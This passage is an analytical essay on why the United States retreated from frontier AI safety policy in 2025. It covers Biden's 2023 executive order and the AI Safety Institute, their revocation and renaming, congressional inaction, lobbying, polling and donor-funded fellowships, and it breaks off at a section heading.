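# Why the United States retreated from frontier AI safety policy: the competing explanations and the evidence for them

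## What was built, what was withdrawn, and how rival explanations can be tested

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 the United States government began making policy to address the severe harms such models might cause, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the systems. Nearly all of this work came from the executive branch. In 2025 a new administration revoked or renamed the main measures, Congress passed no binding rules, and officials spoke about AI mostly as a competition to win. Some of the policy returned in 2026. Observers have offered at least seven competing explanations for the retreat.

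### The measures of 2023

The first measure was a set of voluntary commitments that President Biden secured from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), let outsiders report vulnerabilities, and publish what their systems could and could not do. No law required the companies to keep these commitments. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order three months later, but Congress never passed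 the legislation.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was a very broad document. Its eight guiding principles covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as safety, and the reporting duty for frontier developers fits on one of the 36 pages that *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up in the Federal Register. That duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large models, trained on broad data and usable in many settings, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

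- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards against these uses.

Nobody can check a definition like that against a model that does not exist yet. Until the Commerce Department settled on technical conditions, the order used a compute threshold, which covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, though real training runs fall short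 of the theoretical maximum.

Developers above the threshold had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They did not need the government's permission to proceed. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

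In the same week, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a common statement. That statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. The declaration was not binding, but the countries resolved to cooperate and to meet again. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, endorsed a statement on *Safety Testing* (2023), also published by the UK government.

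Washington used the occasion to announce an AI Safety Institute (AISI). In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and assigned it to develop standards and evaluate the most advanced models in support of Biden's order. The announcement did not mention any power to compel companies to hand over their models. The institute remained largely a plan for some time. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named its first director, NIST's notice, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, still included a sentence saying the institute "will be established".

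Congress had voted on none of these measures. A later president could undo the American ones without asking it.

### What went in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025) revoked it along with other Biden-era actions, 78 in all. It listed the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complained of diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI.

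Three days later, Trump issued a separate order on AI. He made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that obstructed the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed.

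On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of the testing was to continue. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list of examples omits evasion of human control, which Biden's order had named alongside weapons and cyberattack. CAISI also got the new job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

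In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025) saw it as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Both can be right, because MacKenzie's reading is based on the institute's tasks and Carvao's on the priorities reflected in its new name.

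Congress had no AI safety law to repeal. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how both chambers explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, members were instead considering preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from making or enforcing most of their own AI laws, with no federal law to take their place. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration proposed preempting state laws for ten years, with a threat to withhold federal money from states that disobeyed, and that Congress rejected the proposal. Trump pursued preemption again in December 2025 with another executive order.

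Official language changed as well. In early 2025, at the Paris AI summit that succeeded Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone's essay on what advocates should do, opens with that line.

The retreat therefore had four parts, and different people decided each of them.

| Part of the retreat | Before 2025 | In 2025 | Who decided |
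|---|---|---|---|
| Congress stopped pursuing binding frontier rules | Both chambers explored legislation | No binding frontier rules | Members of the House and Senate |
| The executive branch withdrew federal measures | Executive Order 14110; the AI Safety Institute | Revocation in January; new name and tasks in June | The president and the Commerce Secretary |
| Official language turned from safety to competition | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Global AI dominance" | The president, vice president and department heads |
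| Washington tried to stop states from legislating | States passed AI laws of their own | Proposed ten-year moratorium, which Congress rejected; an executive order in December | The White House and its allies in Congress |

One cause need not explain all four. A president can revoke an order with one signature, while a bill can fail in Congress without anyone deciding to block it. The same Congress that passed no frontier rules also refused to stop the states from passing their own, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which Washington as a whole simply turned against regulation.

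### The explanations on offer

- Trump won the November 2024 election with the backing of the tech right, technology investors and executives such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks who opposed AI regulation, and his administration then did what they wanted. Kraus puts the Trump administration's influence first among the causes, though he writes more about the administration than about its backers.
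- AI companies praised regulation in 2023 and then used money and access to defeat it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.
- Fear of falling behind China made every rule look like a handicap. Kraus thinks this rivalry had sharpened before Trump returned, so that he "arguably" inherited stronger incentives to innovate at all costs.
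- Effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, supplied the donors behind much early AI safety work, and when its reputation fell the policy lost credibility too. Senator Ted Cruz holds something close to a hostile version: he accused an AI policy nonprofit of pushing safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship", a charge that concerns the advocates' politics and, in the words Kraus quotes, does not name EA.
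- Advocates of safety policy made mistakes of their own, in what they asked for and whom they worked with. The AI Now Institute comes nearest to this view, since it argues that talk of existential risk crowded out harms already under way and that voluntary, industry-led safety work tied governments more closely to the companies.
- Prominent people warned of catastrophe in 2023, and over the next two years the public mostly saw useful and profitable products. Kraus lists AI's "growing track record of success" among the causes and thinks it made the lobbyists' work easier.
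- The agreement of 2023 was never deep, so there was less to retreat from than it seemed. The AI Now Institute writes of a "superficial consensus" on guardrails that fell away once power moved towards deregulation.

Kraus and the AI Now Institute appear more than once because both think several causes worked together.

The shallow-momentum explanation relies on the idea of a policy window, a short period when attention, a proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a measure can pass. A window can close without anyone acting to close it. Whittlestone describes interest in AI safety as having "waxed and waned dramatically" and advises advocates to have proposals ready for the next rise. If 2023 was such a window, the question becomes why so little became law while it was open.

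### Four tests

All seven explanations sound plausible, and a skilled writer could arrange the events to support any of them. Four questions help to tell them apart, and an invented example shows how. In June, a town council votes down a lower speed limit, and a resident blames a haulage firm that gave money to the mayor's campaign.

A supposed cause must come before its effect. The firm paid in March, so its money could have mattered. A payment in July would have been too late to be the cause, which would have ruled out the explanation. Methodologists call this kind of requirement a hoop test. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, while passing it lends some support but doesn't prove the explanation.

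Another test is whether evidence connects the cause to the decision. Political scientists call this process tracing, which BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* defines as the use of clues within a case to decide between possible explanations. The resident searches the council's files and finds no letter from the firm and no record of a meeting. The mayor spoke and voted for the lower limit, but councillors who had never taken the firm's money outvoted him. Her explanation passed the test of timing but fails this one. An email in which the firm drafted the winning motion would have been a "smoking gun", strong support by itself, but the lack of one weighs less, because people who trade favours have reason not to write them down. The method is also easy to abuse, because a story with no gaps can be mistaken for one with evidence at every step. Collier (2011) complains in *Understanding process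 tracing* that scholars often invoke the method but too often neither understand it well nor apply it rigorously.

An explanation can be tested against its rivals if it predicts something they do not. Another resident says that angry drivers, rather than the firm's money, defeated the plan. Both accounts predict the vote, so we cannot use it to choose between them. But if the firm's money influenced councillors, they should have resisted the limit most on the roads its lorries use. Drivers' anger gives no reason to expect that pattern.

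An explanation can be tested against cases where its proposed cause was absent. If the next town, where the firm gave nothing, also voted down a lower limit, that would count against the money as the explanation, although the two towns may differ in other ways. For the American retreat, the comparisons include the states, other countries and the United States at a later date. In June 2026 Trump, still in office, signed a new order on advanced models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes it as expanding voluntary oversight short of formal licensing, with some tasks similar to those in the order he had revoked.

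None of these tests assigns each cause a percentage of the blame, and such percentages would be misleading. Suppose the revocation of January 2025 required both Trump's victory and the absence of any statute behind Biden's order. If Trump had lost, the order would have survived. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, no president could have removed it by signing an order. Each cause could then be credited with the whole result, and the shares would add up to 200%. Conversely, if pressure from investors and fear of China were each enough to change how officials spoke, removing only one would have changed nothing, and testing them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

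## The order of events: did the retreat begin before the November 2024 election?

Trump's victory in November 2024 cannot explain why members of Congress had already changed their minds in May, unless they expected him to win. Each of the four parts of the retreat therefore has to be dated separately. The table covers the federal record from the announcement of the AI Safety Institute to the revocation of Biden's order. An "advance" is any step towards frontier AI safety policy, binding or not.

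| Date | Event | Direction | Part of the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute | Advance | Executive measures |
| April 2024 | Rep. Jay Obernolte rejects licences for frontier AI | Retreat | Congress |
| May 2024 | Rep. Ted Lieu says fear of frontier models is not enough to legislate on | Retreat | Congress, language |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials begin talks on AI risks in Geneva | Advance | Executive measures |
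| 15 May 2024 | Senate working group publishes its AI roadmap | Mixed | Congress |
| 16 May 2024 | Axios declares that the "doomers" have lost | Retreat, mostly in Silicon Valley | Language |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety commitments at Seoul | Advance | Closest to executive measures |
| 31 July 2024 | Senate Commerce Committee approves a bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law | Advance | Congress, though not binding rules |
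| 29 August 2024 | AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Advance | Executive measures |
| September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes a reporting rule for developers | Advance | Executive measures |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI | Advance | Executive measures |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | | |
| 20–21 November 2024 | Safety institutes from several countries meet in San Francisco | Advance | Executive measures |
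| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Retreat | Executive measures |

Before the election, every retreat on the list is a statement by a legislator or a journalist, and every executive branch action is an advance. Some of that contrast arises because events with a clear date, such as an agreement or a revocation, are easier to list than a bill's failure to reach a vote. Inaction in Congress therefore appears mainly through interviews. The fourth part of the retreat, the attempt to stop states from legislating, is not on the list because it happened in 2025.

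### Two members of the House

The most detailed account of the change in Congress, published by Politico in May 2024, described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. The chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch had joined it. The campaigners argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico reported that the campaign had already led key lawmakers to back away from some of their more worried rhetoric.

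Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of those lawmakers. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation to prevent several frightening scenarios. By May 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress had to crack down on advanced systems. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, but that to legislate he would need to know what threat or harm he was trying to stop.

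The task force's chairman, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. In an April interview he called requiring licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" for Washington, and he thought scepticism about licensing was spreading. He believed his colleagues had become more realistic, accepting that AI could have very serious effects but not expecting "an army of evil robots" to take over the world. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told Politico that the more people learned about some of these models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done.

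This is good evidence of when the change happened but weaker evidence of why. Lieu did change his position, and his two statements are about a year apart. Obernolte's remarks show that he opposed licences and believed others were coming round to that view, but not that he had changed his own mind. The lobbying may not have caused the change, because legislators hear from many sides and those who are already sceptical may be the most willing to keep talking to IBM.

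Neither Lieu nor Obernolte dismissed frontier risk for good. In July 2026 Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that he called for federal legislation because he thought Trump's voluntary order of that year was not enough. Obernolte published a draft bill in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Legis1, the draft would require top developers to disclose the safety and security risks of new models, and would also preempt state AI laws. In 2024 Obernolte had turned against licensing, which is only one kind of binding rule, so supporting mandatory disclosure did not contradict that position.

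### The Senate roadmap

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young led the Senate's work on AI. Schumer had promised a timetable of months rather than years, according to ABC 17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI*. The four organised three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and nine forums that autumn, with more than 150 experts. They published a roadmap on 15 May 2024, but it did not contain a bill.

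The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left legislating to the Senate's committees and pressed them harder on some subjects than on others. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, as soon as possible, and supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law". On frontier risk, it encouraged committees to "consider" rules based on what AI systems can do, and to work out which circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before release. If tests could not yet measure a capability directly, committees could look at proxies in the meantime, which left room for something like the compute threshold in Biden's order.

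The senators still took frontier risk seriously, though their roadmap placed no duty on anyone. They wanted money for the AI Safety Institute and for model evaluation tools at the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and to estimate how likely it was and how much harm it could do. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it classifies nuclear secrets.

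Technology companies widely welcomed the roadmap's light touch and promise of federal spending, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* called civil society groups' reactions "almost uniformly negative". In Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, saw the influence of "Big Tech lobbyists" in the roadmap. The AI Now Institute's directors said that a long list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law", as quoted in Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*. Five days after the roadmap came out, the privacy organisation EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report" against it.

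Most of these critics were concerned mainly with other subjects, so their complaints don't show that the Senate had abandoned safety. According to Axios (2024), the shadow report called for enforceable laws on racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, poverty and climate change. Greer's complaint was about policing, immigration and workers' rights. People whose main concern was frontier risk were kinder. Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, applauded the senators for recognising the risks of AGI, though he wanted regulation urgently. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) recommended ways to turn the roadmap into legislation, which suggests that the institute still thought legislation was possible.

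The relief among opponents of regulation is stronger evidence. In *Framework offers regulatory approach, pushes committees to develop detailed policy*, the industry group Chamber of Progress welcomed the absence of "AI scaremongering" and of any call for a single federal AI agency. It contrasted the Senate's approach with that of the states, which it thought penalised innovation. Reason magazine told readers who favour innovation without prior permission that they should be "somewhat relieved".

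It is unclear whether the senators refused to legislate or only put it off. Fortune (2024) wrote that they had "punted". *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Schumer told his critics the roadmap was there to inform committees, which might produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of the year. Young was less hopeful. Asked at a Washington AI expo the week before whether Congress would pass a big regulatory bill, he said, "Not in the really near term" (The Washington Times, 2024).

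Firms that advise companies on Washington expected a delay too. Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) called a comprehensive AI law unlikely before the next Congress, and DLA Piper's *Senate unveils long-anticipated AI roadmap* (2024) said targeted legislation could well follow the election. Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* explains the reasons most fully. Few legislative days remained, and Congress had to spend them on government funding, the annual defence bill and the farm bill. Members could attach AI provisions to one of those, but would be reluctant to attach anything important in case it stopped the whole package from passing. This explanation doesn't depend on whether frontier AI is dangerous or on who lobbied whom, because a lack of time can stop even a bill that most members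 would vote for.

In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, published by early September 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists cited the lack of movement on AI regulation as a sign that the industry's campaign to educate Congress had worked. Lobbyists have an interest in saying so, and Congress would have made just as little progress because of its calendar.

### Silicon Valley's tone and Washington's

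The day after the roadmap, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, which people still cite as the moment the safety side lost. "Doomers" is a mocking name for those who think AI might wipe out humanity. Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI prompted the article. He was the last influential leader there known to question Sam Altman's push to deploy AI quickly. Accelerationists, who regard slowing AI down as a crime against its future benefits, now controlled much of the industry's money. Doom had come to look far-fetched as the public got used to the limits and frustrations of the available tools. Elon Musk, an early doomer, was putting billions into his own AI company.

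The headline is broader than the article, whose evidence is nearly all about Silicon Valley. Axios found the opposite in Washington, where doomers and critics of AI's everyday harms both had "some footholds," Biden's order was beginning to take effect, and Congress was only starting to discuss legislation. A year later, Axios (2025) described a change in Washington: "Safety, civil rights and moving slowly are out," while beating China and leading the world were in. Two articles by one outlet are thin evidence, but they suggest that the industry changed its tone first and the government followed after the change of president.

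The roadmap is only weak evidence that the retreat began earlier, even with "innovation" in its title. Schumer's group had already emphasized innovation, which Frazier writes *remained* its North Star. The roadmap's introduction also lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the reasons the group came together. Lieu's shift is better evidence of an early change in language, because he spoke about the same danger at two different times.

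### What the executive branch was still building

While Congress delayed, the executive branch and its foreign partners kept working on AI safety. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, sixteen companies, including the leading American developers and China's Zhipu, adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining which severe risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. This condition for stopping went beyond the promises of July 2023, which had been about testing and openness, but the companies chose their own thresholds and nobody could enforce the commitments.

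On 29 August the AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute had no power to require this. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting required by Biden's order a regular obligation. The national security memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October made the institute the companies' main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. It also told the institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months into the next presidential term.

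Even the election did not immediately halt this. Two weeks after the vote, the American institute hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco. On 3 December, Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the order "faces peril", along with the institute's power and reach. He was anticipating what Trump might do, since nobody had withdrawn anything yet.

The dates fit the usual account, in which Congress retreated first and the executive branch kept expanding its safety work until the presidency changed hands. But the two branches may have differed less than this suggests. Leicht argues that founding an institution meets far less resistance than regulating an industry, because a new institute costs companies almost nothing. Most of what expanded in 2024 was voluntary and what stalled was binding, so the apparent difference between the branches might instead reflect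 how much the measures would cost companies.

Two entries in the table don't fit the expected split between the branches. The bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, so at least one committee was willing to advance a measure that companies could accept. The Commerce Department's proposed rule was compulsory, so Biden's officials were still willing to impose duties on developers. Leicht's distinction therefore fits Congress well and the administration less well. Neither measure was complete when Biden left office, and the institute entered 2025 without a statute to protect it.

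### Acting on a result before it happens

The early dates in Congress do not yet rule out the election as a cause, because people may have acted on what they expected to follow from it. In the town council example, even a payment in July could have influenced the June vote if the haulage firm had promised it in May. Trump had pledged in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, so anyone working on AI policy could guess what his victory would mean. A company might hold out for better terms, a Republican legislator might wait for a friendlier president, and a Democrat might decide that the effort would be wasted.

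Steptoe's analysis shows that well-informed people planned around the vote. The firm told readers that progress in the next Congress would depend largely on the election's outcome, and that Schumer might by then be leading the minority. But this was planning for an uncertain result, and an election year shortens the calendar whoever is ahead. Such planning and the shorter calendar would both have slowed AI bills in 2024 even if everyone had expected Biden to win comfortably. Trump's victory would be the cause of the slowdown only if people had held back because they thought he would win.

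One way to test whether the prospect of a Trump win reduced interest in frontier AI rules would be to compare that interest with his chances over the summer of 2024. His chances rose after Biden's poor debate on 27 June and fell back once Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. If legislators and companies were acting on a likely Trump win, their interest should have dropped in early July and partly recovered in August. If lobbying or the lack of visible harm was reducing their interest independently, there is no reason to expect that dip. A researcher would need dated statements from the same people across the summer. Obernolte's and Lieu's remarks can't be used for this test because both came before the debate, but they do show that interest had started to fall while the race was still close.

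Republicans who expected a Trump victory had a reason to wait, but worried Democrats had a reason to hurry while there was still a president who would sign a bill. Lieu, a Democrat, nevertheless became less eager in this period. He could have given up because he thought the cause was lost, but when he spoke to Politico he asked for evidence of a threat, which a Trump victory would not have provided.

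Young's remark is even harder to explain as anticipation of a Trump victory. He said that people who learned more about the models grew comfortable with the steps the government had already taken. By May 2024 nearly all of those steps had come from the executive branch, and Trump had promised to cancel the most important of them. A senator who expected Trump to win had little reason to cite them as reassurance. Perhaps, though, Young was only being polite about President Biden, with whom he had to work.

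Publicly stated reasons are limited evidence, because politicians seldom admit to stalling until an election. Private records from before the vote would be more conclusive. A lobbying firm's memo advising a client to delay until January, or committee emails postponing a frontier AI bill because Trump was going to win, would suggest that policy stalled in anticipation of the election. Records of staff complaining about a full calendar, or repeating IBM's case against licences, would suggest other causes. For now, the public statements of spring 2024 favour causes that were already present and didn't depend on who won.

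The election still played a part in what Congress did later. In 2024, Schumer, Steptoe and DLA Piper all treated frontier rules as unfinished work that committees could take up again. Republicans then won the Senate, so new leaders would decide whether to take it up, and any bill would go to Trump for his signature.

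## Polls, funding and closed meetings: how deep was the 2023 momentum?

Senators could leave frontier rules unfinished in 2024 without much fear of the voters. Most Americans told pollsters that they wanted safety rules for AI, but hardly any named AI as the country's most important problem. Politicians risk little by taking up or dropping an issue that has wide support but low salience, meaning that people give it little weight when they vote or set priorities. AI safety may have been that kind of issue from the start, in which case the momentum of 2023 was weaker than the summits and signing ceremonies suggested.

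### What people support and what they vote on

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults. Respondents were asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

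Gallup also asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults between July 1 and 19, 2026, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The most common answers were government and poor leadership (28%) and immigration (12%). AI had no category of its own, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", stayed at or below 1% from January to July.

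In a district of 1,000 voters who matched both polls, about 800 would want to keep safety rules and 90 would prefer speed. About 120 would name immigration as the main problem and 110 the cost of living, but at most ten would name technology. A member of Congress who opposed safety rules would disagree with 800 constituents but risk perhaps ten votes. This is only an illustration, since the polls are from different years and neither was limited to voters, but it shows how 80% support can put very little pressure on a politician.

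People can care about an issue without naming it first in response to an open question, though. Only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment in July 2026, yet 41% of registered voters told Pew that environment and climate policy was very important to their vote in that year's midterm elections. When Pew gave respondents a list of 16 issues, 44% called AI very important, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%.

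Some of that 44% may have little to do with frontier risk. In the same survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but that when voters had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its effect on local resources is voting on AI, but may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

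Public support for caution on AI probably didn't fall before the government retreated. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down. In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. The pollsters asked different questions, so the two figures don't measure a trend. But neither suggests that the public had turned against caution, which makes it hard to blame the retreat on voters changing their minds.

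The AI Policy Institute's figures need to be read with care because an advocacy group chooses which questions to ask, how to word them and which answers to publicise. In its polling, 72% of people said they would slow down AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a lower figure from another 2023 survey, which let people answer that the pace was fine: 49% thought it was too fast, and 30% thought it was fine.

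A later poll by the institute has a similar weakness. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% wanted mandatory safety measures and approval from a government board before release, 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. These figures add up to 100%, so people who wanted companies to disclose their risks but opposed an approval board had no answer that fit their view. The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not the effect of the wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a margin of 4.2 points for a poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

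Gallup's partner had no obvious interest in slower AI, so the Gallup result is better evidence that most people lean towards caution. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which many people may want for reasons unrelated to frontier models, and Gallup didn't ask which rules respondents wanted to keep. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, a figure that politicians who preferred to talk about winning could quote instead.

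### Briefings, forums and fellows

The pressure for frontier rules in 2023 may have come from experts rather than voters. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025) credits experts who reached politicians early. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were happy to admit it, and safety advocates could offer them a clear explanation from leading scientists, along with warnings. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Leicht writes that Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the British AI Safety Institute, which other countries then copied.

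The method worked best on people who had not yet formed a view. By 2025, Leicht argues, politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they had less use for a neutral explainer. They could also find out which side an expert had taken in earlier fights over regulation. Leicht offers this as an interpretation and doesn't document what was said to Sunak. But it explains how a small number of advocates could achieve so much in a year, and why they couldn't simply do it again.

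Schumer's work in the Senate also relied on experts. His nine AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023 were closed-door meetings, although Tech Policy Press, a news site, later compiled what it could about them. Closed meetings are common in Congress and can help senators ask basic questions without embarrassment. But they also leave voters with little idea of what anyone agreed to, so a senator can later lose interest without breaking a public promise.

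Donors paid for some of the staff who worked on AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, examined fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. Its main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create. By then, more than a dozen fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who led the AI work with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had proposed licences for advanced AI.

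Critics had two main objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's fellows might help write the rules for both companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to existential danger would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing.

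Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But in a 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

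Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, described the influence as covert, which is too strong for the fellowships because Horizon named fellows and their backgrounds on its website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because so few congressional staff understood technology.

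An email from April 2023 is a better example of work done in private. In it, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND think tank, circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final.

The results suggest that this access had limited influence, and a fellow's presence in an office doesn't prove that they changed the senator's mind. Three of the four senators behind the May 2024 roadmap had employed Horizon fellows, yet the roadmap imposed no duties. Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan, and Obernolte rejected licences a year after Alstott's email. Experts and donors helped to put frontier risk on the agenda, but they could not make legislators accept the drawbacks of acting on it.

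### What became law

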